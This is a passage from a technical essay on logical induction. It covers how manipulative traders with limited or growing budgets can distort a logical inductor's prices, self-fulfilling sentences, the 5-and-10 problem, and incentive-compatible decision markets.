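Together, the two arguments show that a manipulator with limited losses can never make the prices violate the criterion, and that such a manipulator could have produced any logical inductor of this kind. Someone who knows only that the prices meet the criterion therefore cannot tell whether a trader with limited losses has been distorting them.

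### How much distortion a budget can buy

To estimate the size of the distortion, we need to know how quickly other traders can profit from it. In the easiest case, a program efficiently generates one theorem per day, and the deductive process settles each theorem the day after it comes up for trading. If the price of today's theorem is p, today's distortion is 1 − p.

Consider a trader on the firm's list, the corrector, who knows that the listed sentences are theorems. It starts with one dollar and spends half its wealth on each day's theorem. With wealth w, it buys w/(2p) shares, and the next day each share is worth a dollar. Its new wealth is

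w/2 + w/(2p) = w·[1 + (1 − p)/(2p)].

At a price of 50 cents, the corrector's wealth grows by half in a day. At 90 cents, it grows by about 5.6 percent. Under this formula, the number of shares grows without bound as the price approaches zero, so at prices below 50 cents the corrector buys w shares instead, which multiplies its wealth by 2 − p. Its order is then continuous, and at least half its wealth is always safe.

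The logarithm of its wealth grows by at least 0.405·(1 − p) each day, where 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 1.5. But the corrector's wealth cannot grow forever, because no trader at place k with budget b can win more than (3 + c)·2^(k+b) dollars. Adding up the daily growth gives

total distortion over all days ≤ about [ln(3 + c) + (k + b)·ln 2] / 0.405.

If the manipulator can lose one dollar and the corrector has k + b = 20, the limit is about 38 days' worth of full distortion, where one day's worth means pricing a theorem at zero for a day. The corrector starts with one dollar, so b = 1 and it is trader 19 on the list. Trader 19 cannot join the firm until day 19, so the first 18 days could add as many as 18 more days' worth. This assumes that the corrector counts its wealth from the day it enters.

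For a constant price, the corrector's growth rate gives the maximum duration directly:

| Price of each day's theorem | Corrector's wealth multiplies by | Longest possible duration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 1.75 a day | about 27 days |
| 50 cents | 1.5 a day | about 38 days |
| 75 cents | 1.167 a day | about 99 days |
| 90 cents | 1.056 a day | about 282 days |
| 99 cents | 1.005 a day | about 3,027 days |

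The days need not be consecutive. These limits cover distortion from every source, including bad traders on the firm's own list.

The corrector's copy has a weight of 2^(−20), so its starting dollar is worth about a millionth of a real dollar. It can win at most 4 real dollars, one from the manipulator, two from the rest of the firm and one from MarketMaker. Those 4 dollars are about 4 million in the corrector's own units, which is how it can win 4 million dollars when the manipulator has only one. The bound of 38 comes from how long it takes to turn a millionth of a dollar into 4 dollars.

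The manipulator's budget therefore makes little difference, since raising it from one dollar to a million raises the limit only from 38 to about 68. The corrector's place on the list matters much more, and the prices are better protected the earlier it comes. If the simplest program that can recognize the theorems is trader 1,000 instead of trader 19, the limit rises to about 1,715, plus up to 999 days before that trader can enter.

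The bound also rules out some kinds of permanent distortion. A manipulator cannot keep the price 1/n dollars too low on every day n, because the sum of those gaps is infinite. A gap of 1/n² dollars is possible, because even a trader who put all its money into each day's theorem from day 2 onwards would only double its wealth (the product of the daily growth factors is 2). The same gap would violate the criterion if the sentence were already settled on the day of the trade, but here it is still open, so the corrector's wealth limits how many shares it can buy.

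### When theorems take longer to settle

The corrector can reuse its money each day only because each theorem settles the next day. If settlement takes 30 days, it has to divide its dollar into 30 accounts and use each one once every 30 days. The same calculation then gives

30 × [ln 30 + ln(3 + c) + (k + b)·ln 2] / 0.405,

or about 1,380 days' worth of full distortion instead of 38. The corrector knows just as much as before, but it has to wait longer for its money.

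The problem gets worse if the delays keep growing. Suppose the sentence for day n settles on day 2n. A corrector that makes one bet at a time can bet on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or only 20 times in the first million days. It can instead spread its money over all the sentences between one power of two and the next, but then each bet is tiny. These small bets are enough to push the average distortion in each period towards zero, but they don't limit the total distortion, because each period is twice as long as the one before.

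Garrabrant and colleagues deal with slow settlement in their proof that a logical inductor learns to price theorems near one dollar on time. Their trader never holds more than one share in total of sentences that may still be open. Checking whether a sentence has been settled can take too long for an efficient trader, so theirs runs the check for a limited number of steps and assumes the sentence is open if the check hasn't finished. Its money may therefore remain tied up for some time after the proof has appeared. The trader still makes unlimited profits if the mispricing continues forever, which is enough for the proof. But a manipulator may have a very long time to act between one correction and the next.

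### Sentences that never settle

If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its shares never pay out, so a manipulator with a limited budget can have a permanent effect on the price. Suppose a sceptic thinks such a sentence is worth 30 cents and has 4 dollars to risk. A manipulator holds the price at 60 cents by buying every share the sceptic sells. The sceptic risks 40 cents on each share, so it runs out of money after selling ten. The manipulator has risked 6 dollars on those ten shares. Neither trader gets the money back through settlement, and the sceptic cannot push the price down again unless the price first falls enough for it to close its position at a profit.

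Different logical inductors can also have different limiting prices for the same undecidable sentence. By Wentworth's argument, a trader with limited losses could produce any of these limits, although the argument does not establish how much the trader would have to lose to produce each one. There is no true answer to measure the distortion against, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one limit over another.

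The manipulator still cannot set any price it likes, because related sentences have prices too. If it raises φ to 60 cents while "not φ" stays at 70, another trader can sell one share of each for $1.30. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so that trader owes one dollar and keeps 30 cents, whether or not anyone ever settles φ. The manipulator therefore also has to move the price of "not φ" and of every other sentence with a known logical connection to φ.

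Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of seven sentences. Exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to make each group's prices add up to about 3. A manipulator could raise the price of one sentence for a long time, but the prices of the other six would have to fall by the same amount in total.

"Logical Induction" also gives a minimum price. In the limit, the price of any sentence that the axioms do not refute is at least C·2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant for the particular logical inductor. Likewise, the price of any sentence that the axioms do not prove ends up at least C·2^(−κ) below one dollar. A manipulator therefore cannot make an undecidable sentence look certain forever. But for a sentence whose shortest program is 100 bits long, this margin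 is about C/10³⁰, which is too small to rule out a price of 99 cents.

### No computable deadline

The limit of 38 restricts the amount of distortion but not its timing. A manipulator can save its budget until day ten million, and the bound will be no smaller then.

For theorems in general, nobody can compute a date after which the price is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and return a day after which the price would stay within that margin of one dollar, provided the sentence was a theorem. Someone could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

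- One search looks for a proof.
- The other looks for a margin and a day past the program's deadline on which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof and the second never finds anything. If it is not a theorem, its limiting price is below one dollar, so the second search eventually succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence, so no program can compute the deadlines.

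This result holds even if every trader is honest. It means there is no computable deadline after which a user who sees a low price for a theorem can conclude that any distortion has passed.

### One well-timed lie

A manipulator may need the price to be wrong only once. For example, a company that sells a cipher may care about the price of a mathematical conjecture only on the day a customer signs the contract. The criterion does not prevent this, because changing prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets it.

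The proof of that fact explains why. Suppose a trader exploits one market, and a second market has the same prices except during the first N days. The trader might not exploit the second market, because its later orders could depend on those early prices. For instance, it might buy a number of shares every day equal to the price on day 1. Garrabrant and colleagues build a modified trader with the first market's early prices written into its program. It ignores the second market's prices on those days and makes the same later trades as the original. The two traders' net worths can differ only by a fixed amount, set during the first N days. If the original trader makes unlimited profits from limited risk in the first market, the modified trader does the same in the second.

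The cost of a one-day lie depends on how many shares the other traders want to buy that day. Suppose the manipulator has never traded before, the sentence is true but still open, and the firm trades nothing else that day. The firm's earlier gains are then below one dollar, and it can never fall more than 2 dollars below its starting point, so it can risk less than 3 dollars. At a price of p it can buy fewer than 3/p shares. The manipulator can hold the price there by selling that many, using the same kind of order as M, and it loses 1 − p dollars on each. Its total loss is less than

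3·(1 − p)/p.

The manipulator needs at most one dollar to hold the price of any such sentence at 75 cents for a day, three dollars to hold it at 50 cents, and 27 dollars to hold it at 10 cents. It needs much less if few traders on the list have noticed that the sentence is true. These figures no longer apply once the deductive process has settled the sentence. Buyers then risk nothing in any plausible world, so Budgeter does not limit their orders, and holding the price down for even one day could cost far more.

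These amounts are small because the firm is small. An operator could multiply all the firm's orders by 1,000, and the prices would still meet the criterion. The firm could then risk up to about 2,001 dollars in a day, and holding a true sentence at 50 cents could cost the manipulator that much instead of 3 dollars. But a larger firm helps on a given day only if some of its traders can already detect that the price is wrong and still have money to bet.

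## A manipulator with unlimited funds or more computing power

The criterion survives a manipulator with a limited budget because the manipulator's total losses can never exceed some fixed number c. But a government or a rich company might keep topping up trader A's account, so that no such number exists. Let L(n) be the most that A has lost in any plausible world by the end of day n. If L(n) grows without limit, the criterion can fail. The 2016 paper does not discuss this case, and the results about L(n) below are derived from its lemmas.

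### Holding down a settled sentence

Suppose the deductive process outputs "1+1=2" on the first day, and A wants to keep that sentence's price at 50 cents forever. A can take the opposite side of every order the firm places on the sentence and add a second order that pulls the price towards 50 cents. The price then stays there for as long as A can pay. The market fails the criterion, as in the first section's 50-cent example.

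Breaking the criterion this way is extremely expensive, because Budgeter does not limit orders to buy a settled sentence. The firm's list includes a trader who orders 2ⁿ shares on day n whenever the price is clearly below a dollar, since writing that number takes only n + 1 binary digits. If this is trader 20, its copies have a total weight of 2^(−20), and on day 60 they buy about 1.1 trillion shares, so A loses 550 billion dollars to this trader alone. Other traders on the list order 2^(n²) and 2^(n³) shares, so A's daily loss eventually outgrows all of these.

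### Occasional lies on a slowly growing budget

A can break the criterion for much less money by using sentences that are still open. In the previous section's list of theorems, each theorem settles the day after it comes up for trading. Suppose A holds the price at 50 cents only occasionally.

Let ℓ be A's total loss in dollars before one of these lies. By the previous section's argument about a one-day lie, the firm has less than 3 + ℓ dollars to risk. Each share the firm buys at 50 cents puts 50 cents at risk and costs A 50 cents when the theorem settles, so the lie costs A less than 3 + ℓ dollars. The firm's trades in other sentences don't change this bound, because A's order cancels the firm's order for the theorem, and MarketMaker then has to set the other prices so that the remaining orders gain almost nothing.

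A's total loss is therefore below 3 dollars after one lie, 9 after two, 21 after three, and 3·(2^j − 1) after j lies. If the sponsor's total payments have no upper limit, A can always save enough for the next lie, however slowly the money arrives. With a total allowance of log₂ n dollars by day n, A can afford the first lie on day 8, the second on day 512 and the third on day 2,097,152.

A trader can exploit this market by buying a share of the day's theorem at any price up to 50 cents and reducing its order steadily to zero as the price rises to 60 cents. It never has more than 60 cents at risk, and it earns 50 cents from each of the infinitely many lies.

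As far as A's money is concerned, the criterion therefore survives if some fixed number limits A's total losses, even if that number is a trillion dollars. Without such a limit, A can break the criterion even if its losses grow as slowly as log₂ n.

### How much distortion a growing budget buys

A market with three lies in two million days is still a good source of forecasts, so it makes sense to measure the damage as well. The bounds from the previous section hold on every day n if L(n) replaces c, because their proofs use only what has happened up to that day. If trader k never risks more than b dollars, its winnings by day n are below

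(3 + L(n))·2^(k+b).

For theorems that settle the next day, the average distortion over n days is at most about

[ln(3 + L(n)) + (k + b)·ln 2] / (0.405·n),

where k and b belong to the corrector, the trader who recognizes the theorems and reinvests its winnings. We count the days from when the corrector joins the firm.

Suppose A can lose one more dollar every day, so L(n) = n, and k + b = 20. The average distortion is then at most about 0.46 after 100 days, 0.05 after 1,000 and 0.006 after 10,000. A's money enters this bound only through a logarithm, so even enormous sums do not help A much. With an allowance of n⁵ dollars, A can lose a million billion dollars by day 1,000, but the average distortion is still at most 0.12.

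A can keep the distortion from fading only by losing exponentially growing amounts of money. At a constant price of 50 cents, the corrector's wealth grows by half every day, and beyond the first few dollars, that money can only come from A. The table shows the day by which A must have lost at least the amount listed, again with k + b = 20.

| Price of each day's theorem | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 trillion |
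|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | day 52 | day 69 | day 103 |
| 75 cents | day 135 | day 180 | day 270 |
| 90 cents | day 385 | day 512 | day 768 |
| 99 cents | day 4,124 | day 5,495 | day 8,237 |

Exponential growth in A's budget is also enough. By the argument about occasional lies, A can hold each day's theorem at 50 cents for n days with less than 3·2ⁿ dollars.

When theorems settle slowly, A can spread its losses over a much longer time. If they take 30 days to settle, the day numbers in the table grow roughly thirtyfold.

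### Close prices can still be exploitable

Prices can always stay close to those of some logical inductor without approximately meeting the criterion. As the first section's example of a settled sentence shows, a trader can exploit even a gap that shrinks towards zero.

There are worse failures than that one, which involves only tiny fractions of a cent. Let P be a logical inductor, and for each day n let φₙ be the sentence that is true exactly when P's own price for it that day is below 50 cents. P's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents, and efficient traders cannot tell which of them are true. Now suppose a second market copies P, except that it prices φₙ at 51 cents if the sentence is true and 49 cents if it is false. In the long run, its prices stay within about a cent of P's. Yet a trader who buys at 51 cents and sells at 49 wins 49 cents a share every time, because the price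 shows whether the sentence is true.

Averaging two good markets can cause the same problem. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor, and *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers with a counterexample that uses the same sentences φₙ:

1. Let f(n) be the time it takes to compute P's price for φₙ on day n.
2. Build a second logical inductor P′ by the usual algorithm, but let its traders run in time polynomial in f(n) instead of n.
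3. These traders can compute P's price and so find out whether φₙ is true. The price in P′ therefore approaches a dollar when φₙ is true and zero when it is false.
4. P's price is close to 50 cents either way, so the average of the two is close to 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones.
5. An efficient trader buys near 75 cents or sells near 25, waits for the sentence to settle, and repeats. It earns about 25 cents a round.

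On these sentences the average is more accurate than P, with an error of about 25 cents instead of 50, but P meets the criterion and the average does not. The criterion penalizes errors that an efficient trader can detect from the prices, and these are not always the largest errors. A commenter on the post pointed out that the two inductors differ greatly in strength, and asked whether the average would work if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices. The post does not answer this question.

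### Three weaker standards

One way to relax the criterion is to charge a fee of, say, one cent a share and require only that no efficient trader exploits the market after paying it. It would then be acceptable for a settled sentence to be permanently half a cent too cheap, but not for A to lie occasionally at 50 cents, since the trader who profits from those lies would still make 49 cents each time.

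The fee seems to guarantee that a manipulator who never moves a price by more than a cent does no harm. If a trader could exploit the distorted prices after paying the fee, a second trader could exploit the original market by placing the same orders at the undistorted prices. The second trader would pay at most one cent more per share, which is no more than the fee it saves. Such exploitation is impossible if the original market is a logical inductor.

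But the second trader sees only the undistorted prices and must efficiently compute from them what the first trader would have ordered. It can do this if the manipulator follows a simple continuous rule, such as lowering every price by one cent but never below zero. It can't if the manipulator charges 51 cents for true sentences and 49 for false ones, because the distortion then depends on facts that no efficient trader can compute. In that case the first trader still makes 48 cents a share after the fee. The same difficulty arises in the proof that finitely many changes never matter, but there the trader's program can contain a list of the original prices, whereas a permanent distortion would require an infinite list.

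Another standard limits how fast traders can win, for example by requiring that every efficient trader with limited risk win at most a constant times n dollars by day n, where the constant may depend on the trader. The bound on winnings guarantees this if A loses at most n dollars by day n. This standard still rules out lasting errors in the prices of settled sentences, because a trader who buys 2ⁿ shares on day n would turn them into exponential winnings. But it allows A to misprice theorems on rare days. If A holds the day's theorem at 50 cents on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a trader who stakes everything each time doubles its money on each of those days, and so has only about 2n dollars by day n.

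The weakest of the three guarantees requires only that the average distortion goes to zero on any efficiently generated list of theorems that settle promptly. It holds whenever A's losses grow more slowly than every exponential. The proof doesn't use undistorted prices, because the corrector trades at the actual ones. This guarantee is probably the most useful one for someone who consults the market every day, but it offers little to someone who relies on the price once, on a day the manipulator can predict.

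### Whether the criterion is too strict

The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent and right about every theorem, but a market that posted them every day from the start would still fail the criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum by the pseudonymous Diffractor, gives the argument.

Suppose the axioms prove nothing about an infinite string of zeros and ones. There are 2^m possible values for its first m bits, and a sentence for each. Exactly one of these sentences is true, so their prices must add up to a dollar, or a trader could profit from the inconsistency. For m = 20 there are 1,048,576 sentences, so at least one costs no more than about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

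Each day, a trader sells whatever it bought the day before and spends one dollar on the next sentence in the tree. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back, and its net worth never falls below −1. When it reaches the cheapest sentence at level 20, its dollar buys at least a million shares, and in some plausible world they all pay out. At level 30, its dollar buys at least a billion. The trader's net worth has no upper limit in plausible worlds, so it exploits the market, even though it never sells shares for more than it paid.

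The post builds its tree from statements about the consistency of arithmetic. A commenter noticed that some of these statements imply others, so not every string of bits is possible. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. The first would count profits only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second would require the trader's net worth to rise to infinity and stay high, whereas this trader is usually a dollar down, with occasional spikes. The same commenter argues that constant prices fail the second version too. A trader could look for a growing chain of sentences φ₁, "φ₁ and φ₂", and so on, in which the nth costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on each, never spending more than a dollar in total. If the whole chain is true,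 each purchase pays at least a dollar, so the trader's winnings grow without limit. The commenter only sketches this argument and doesn't explain how to make the orders continuous.

Abram Demski, whose earlier framework for assigning probabilities to sentences Garrabrant and colleagues build on, called Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning. He described an unpublished weaker criterion that counts only money a trader actually makes, not bets that would pay off only in less and less probable worlds. Some constant prices satisfy this criterion, but Demski said it is equivalent to the original whenever the prices are computable. He warned that this describes the theorem only roughly, and credited Eisenstat with most of the work of proving it.

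If he is right, the weaker criterion makes no difference when a computer program writes A's orders, because the prices are then computable and meet either both criteria or neither. Prices distorted by A's occasional lies would fail both in any case, because the trader who profits from the lies collects real money each time.

### Traders with more computing power

Suppose a trader can calculate distant digits of π that no efficient trader can predict. The price of "this digit is a 7" is close to 10 cents. The trader buys a share when the digit is a 7 and sells one when it is not, and waits for each bet to settle before making the next. In ten typical bets it gains 90 cents once and 10 cents nine times, for a total of $1.80. It can continue forever, and the prices still meet the criterion because the criterion covers only efficiently computable traders.

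If the price-setting algorithm ignores this trader, the trader has no effect on the prices, and whoever has promised to trade at those prices bears the loss. If MarketMaker includes the trader's formula in the combined orders, the trader's total gain over its lifetime is less than 3 dollars plus whatever other outsiders can lose. The proof of that limit makes no assumption about computing time. The trader's orders then push prices towards the true answers, and everyone else can read those answers from the prices.

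A manipulator with the same ability but limited losses might push the price from 10 cents down to 5 only when the digit really is a 7. Efficient traders, who could not predict these digits before, could then profit by buying whenever the price drops to 5 cents. The criterion survives any manipulator with limited losses, so the manipulator cannot keep up such a pattern forever.

An operator could instead extend the firm's list to stronger traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works for other classes of traders if a program can list them. The more computing time the traders are allowed, the stronger the inductor is and the slower it runs.

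However, no computable market can protect itself against every computable trader. One such trader runs the market's own algorithm to find the price of φₙ, the sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader submits the strategy "buy one share" for that day. Otherwise it submits "sell one share". Either order is a fixed number, so it is continuous in the prices, and the trader gains at least 50 cents. The market cannot include this trader in its own list, because each program would have to wait for the other to finish.

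### Sparse days and stronger inductors

A market guaranteed to resist only polynomial-time traders also resists stronger ones if we sample its prices rarely enough. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves this for exponential-time traders. If we keep only the prices of any logical inductor on days 2^(2ⁿ) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), and the deductive process also reports only on those days, no exponential-time trader can exploit these prices.

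To see why, suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit them. For some constant c, it needs at most c·2^(n^c) steps to produce its nth strategy. We can then build a trader for the full market that runs this nth strategy on day N = 2^(2ⁿ) and does nothing on all other days. The exponent 2ⁿ eventually overtakes n^c (for c = 3, this happens at n = 10), so the computation takes time polynomial in N. The new trader is therefore efficiently computable and exploits the full market, which contradicts the assumption that the full market is a logical inductor.

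The same method works for other pairs of complexity classes. In effect, the market makes up for its limited computing power by taking longer. The fifth price in the sparse sequence arrives after almost 12 million years of daily trading, while an exponential-time trader makes its fifth decision on its fifth day. The trader can still profit on all the days between the prices in the sparse sequence.

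The converse of the theorem is false, because the prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on can form an exponential-time logical inductor even if the prices on other days never converge. A manipulator could therefore ruin the market on all the days outside this sequence without affecting someone who looked only at the days in it.

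## Traders who can influence whether a sentence comes true

A manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth loses money when the deductive process settles the sentence, so a budget limits the damage. But the truth of some sentences depends on their own prices, and people use the prices of other sentences to make decisions. A trader who moves either kind of price may bring about the outcome it predicts, and would then lose nothing on the bets that moved it.

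### A sentence that comes true if the market believes it

For each day n, let ψₙ be the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is above 50 cents. A price of a dollar makes the sentence true and a share worth a dollar, while a price of zero makes it false and a share worth nothing. Both prices are correct, so nobody can profit from either. Similarly, a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to.

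Suppose the other traders have noticed this and together order 4·(p − 0.5) shares at price p. MarketMaker's price-adjustment map then gives:

| Price | Shares ordered | Price after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | −2 | $0.00 |
| $0.25 | −1 | $0.00 |
| $0.50 | 0 | $0.50 |
| $0.75 | 1 | $1.00 |
| $1.00 | 2 | $1.00 |

The map leaves three prices unchanged, and MarketMaker may choose any of them, depending on which prices it tries first. As with the self-denying sentences, it could not choose exactly 50 cents every day, but the price might stay too close to 50 cents for efficient traders to tell whether it was above or below.

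A manipulator who wants ψₙ to be true orders three shares at any price. The total order becomes 4p + 1, which is positive at every price, so MarketMaker sets the price at a dollar a share. That makes the sentence true, and the manipulator gets its three dollars back. If the manipulator wants the sentence to be false, it sells three shares at any price. The price falls to zero, so it receives nothing for the shares, and it owes nothing on them because the sentence is false.

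If the deductive process settles each sentence before the next one comes up for trading, the manipulator can do this every day forever with a budget of four dollars. It risks three dollars until each sentence settles, but never loses them. The price matches the truth, though it may be a full dollar away from what it would have been without the manipulator. Even though the manipulator decides which sentences are true, the criterion survives, as it does with any trader whose losses are limited.

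*Logical inductors in multistable situations*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asks which price a logical inductor would choose when more than one price would prove correct. In one example, a quantity always equals the market's own estimate of it, so every estimate is correct. According to a reply, the criterion does not require any particular price. The 2016 algorithm does give one, but the price depends on how the algorithm weights the traders, so whoever chooses the weights can influence which self-fulfilling sentences come true.

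### The 5-and-10 problem

Prices also affect the world when somebody acts on them. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between 5 and 10. Its utility is 0.5 if it takes 5 and 1 if it takes 10. Before each choice, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility from each option. It takes 5 if the estimate for 5 is higher and 10 otherwise.

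The agent ought to learn to take 10. But Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, it ends up taking 5 every time.

The agent estimates the probability of φ given ψ as a conditional price, which is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If this ratio is q, a trader can bet on φ given ψ by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling q shares of ψ. The sale exactly pays for the purchase. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − q when φ is true and loses q when it is false.

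Garrabrant's logical inductor resembles the one in the 2016 paper, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. Each round goes as follows:

1. The rich trader bets that the utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and about 0 if it takes 10. No other trader has enough money to change these estimates much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. The utility is 0.5, so the rich trader's bets about taking 5 were accurate and cost it nothing.
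4. The agent did not take 10, so all bets about taking 10 are void.
5. The rich trader still has all its money and does the same in the next round.

An honest trader who knows that taking 10 gives a utility of 1 can bet against the rich trader. Suppose the estimate for taking 10 is 0.02. The honest trader would make 98 cents on a one-dollar conditional share if the agent took 10, but the agent never does, so neither trader's wealth changes. By contrast, when theorems settled promptly, a trader who recognized them grew richer at the manipulator's expense until it could correct the price.

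The criterion still holds because the ordinary prices converge to the right values. "The agent takes 10" is false in every round, so its price approaches zero, and so does the price of "the agent takes 10 and gets a utility of 1". Suppose these prices are 0.01 cents and 0.0002 cents. Both are within a hundredth of a cent of the correct price, but their ratio, which is the conditional probability of getting a utility of 1 if the agent takes 10, is 2 percent when it should be 100 percent. A trader could buy the cheaper sentence and sell the other, but would earn less than a hundredth of a cent per share. If the two prices fall towards zero fast enough, the total profit from such trades stays finite.

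A commenter on the post asked whether the market could bring in traders with enough money to give every action some probability, so that the rich trader would lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 sometimes, and that it isn't enough for the market to give that action some probability.

Eisenstat also described a fix for this example. Suppose the market's prices always respect the logical connectives, and every sentence that has already been proved costs a dollar. Then the conditional estimate is correct, because it is easy to prove that taking 10 gives a utility of 1. But the example represents harder decisions, where nobody can prove what an action would cause and the agent has to learn from experience.

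### Making the agent explore

One remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes 10 whenever the market's probability that it will take 10 is below a small number ε, and likewise for 5. Otherwise, it compares the two estimates as before. Like the self-denying sentence, "the agent takes 10" is now true whenever its price is below ε, so the price cannot stay there. The agent therefore takes 10 in at least about a fraction ε of the rounds, at times that efficient traders cannot predict.

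The rich trader's conditional bets on taking 10 are now settled whenever the agent explores by taking 10. To keep the agent choosing 5, the trader has to hold the estimate for 10 below 0.5, so it sells one-dollar conditional shares for less than 50 cents and then loses more than 50 cents on each when the bets are settled.

The argument about limited budgets then applies again, although Garrabrant does not make this calculation. Suppose the honest trader bets like the corrector in that argument, and each round settles before the next begins. The trader's wealth then grows by at least half each time the agent explores by taking 10. With the same figures as before (a budget of one dollar and k + b = 20), this can happen about 38 times. If the agent explores this way in 1 percent of rounds, the manipulator can keep the agent at 5 for about 3,800 rounds.

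An agent that explores will sometimes take a disastrous action on purpose if it makes many decisions. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action taken to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken because it looks best, particularly if the result depends on what others predict.

To show this, he changes the utility to

(number taken + 100 × the market's probability that the agent takes 5) / 1000.

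An agent that almost always took 5 would get about 0.105 per round, and one that almost always took 10 would get about 0.01. But the timing of exploration is unpredictable to the market, so exploring does not change the market's prediction. Whatever that prediction is, taking 10 adds 0.005 more than taking 5. The agent therefore learns from exploring that 10 is better, takes it almost every time, and loses about nine-tenths of the utility it could have had.

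### Decision markets

Organisations that adopted Robin Hanson's proposal for decision markets could face the same problem. Under it, a decision maker opens a market for each option, chooses an option after seeing the forecasts, and cancels all bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80 percent.

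Suppose the manager pays experts 100 dollars times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of a forecast. If an expert honestly raises A's forecast from 60 to 70 percent, the manager still hires B and cancels A's market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also lowers B's forecast to 65, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect to earn 100 × 0.1² = 1 dollar. The lie about B costs the expert nothing because the manager never finds out how B would have done. The expert misleads the manager only for the payment and doesn't care who gets the job.

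Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance and dividing each payment by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 90 percent and the other developer with probability 10 percent:

- **If the expert is honest,** the manager hires A with probability 10 percent and multiplies the payment by ten. The expected payment is still 1 dollar.
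- **If the expert lies about B,** the improvement to A's forecast still earns 1 dollar on average. But the manager hires B with probability 10 percent and multiplies the penalty for the false forecast by ten, so the lie costs an average of 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 dollars.

Lying now turns an expected gain of 1 dollar into an expected loss of 1.25.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can guarantee honest forecasts in this setting if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. A manager who always picks the favourite therefore cannot have this guarantee. Choosing the less promising options less often also increases the possible payments. If an option has one chance in a thousand of being chosen, the manager has to multiply its payments by a thousand, and the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

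The guarantee covers experts who want to maximize their expected payment from the current forecast and have no other stake in the decision. A friend of developer A might accept an expected loss of 2.25 dollars to get A the job. The friend would probably lose nothing, because the manager hires A with probability 90 percent and then never tests the lie about B. In the other 10 percent of cases, the friend loses 22.50 dollars. Repeating this over many decisions would exhaust a limited budget, but the budget may well be enough to spoil one decision.

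### An auction in which strategies have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without conditional forecasts. They are reluctant to require random exploration, because a theory of choice would then depend on the agent's ability to randomize in ways that its environment cannot predict. In their method, strategies compete to control the agent, and each strategy recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. In every round:

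1. Each strategy bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent actually gets.
4. Every strategy receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) dollars for strategy i in round n.

In the 5-and-10 problem, a strategy that recommends 10 and promises a reward of 1 can bid a dollar in every round and get it back. A manipulator trying to make the agent take 5 has to match that bid and win the tie, but it then receives only 50 cents. It loses 50 cents a round, so 100 dollars would last about 200 rounds. It also cannot bet that taking 10 would go badly, because when it wins the auction, the agent follows its recommendation and takes 5.

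Oesterheld and colleagues define a *boundedly rational inductive agent* by two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a strategy keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and the strategy's total reward on those tests must fall further and further below the total it predicted.

An agent that meets both conditions learns to take 10 in almost every round. The strategy "take 10 and promise 1" always earns the promised reward, so the agent can estimate less than 1 only finitely many times. In the long run, its average reward must be at least its average estimate, so the average reward approaches 1. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, its long-run average reward is at least that minimum.

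They do not consider outsiders who bring their own money, but their proof is easy to extend. If we add up the differences between the agent's estimates and its rewards, the total can never exceed the money that has entered the auction. With an outsider who brings c dollars, the average overestimate after T rounds is therefore at most

(total allowances + c) / T,

which still goes to zero. The outsider's funds can even grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The auction's standard is more forgiving than the logical induction criterion because it concerns averages, which rare mistakes do not affect.

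These guarantees may take a very long time to take effect. With the allowance above, the fifth strategy on the list needs about 150,000 rounds to save 50 cents. If it is the only strategy recommending 10, a richer strategy can make the agent take 5 until then. The richer strategy can also profit by bidding less than the 50 cents it receives, and later use the profit to outbid its rival for longer.

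The theory also covers only agents that maximize the current round's reward, whatever the effect on later rounds. The agent's estimates need not be coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the theory could provide this coherence.

### The hyena problem

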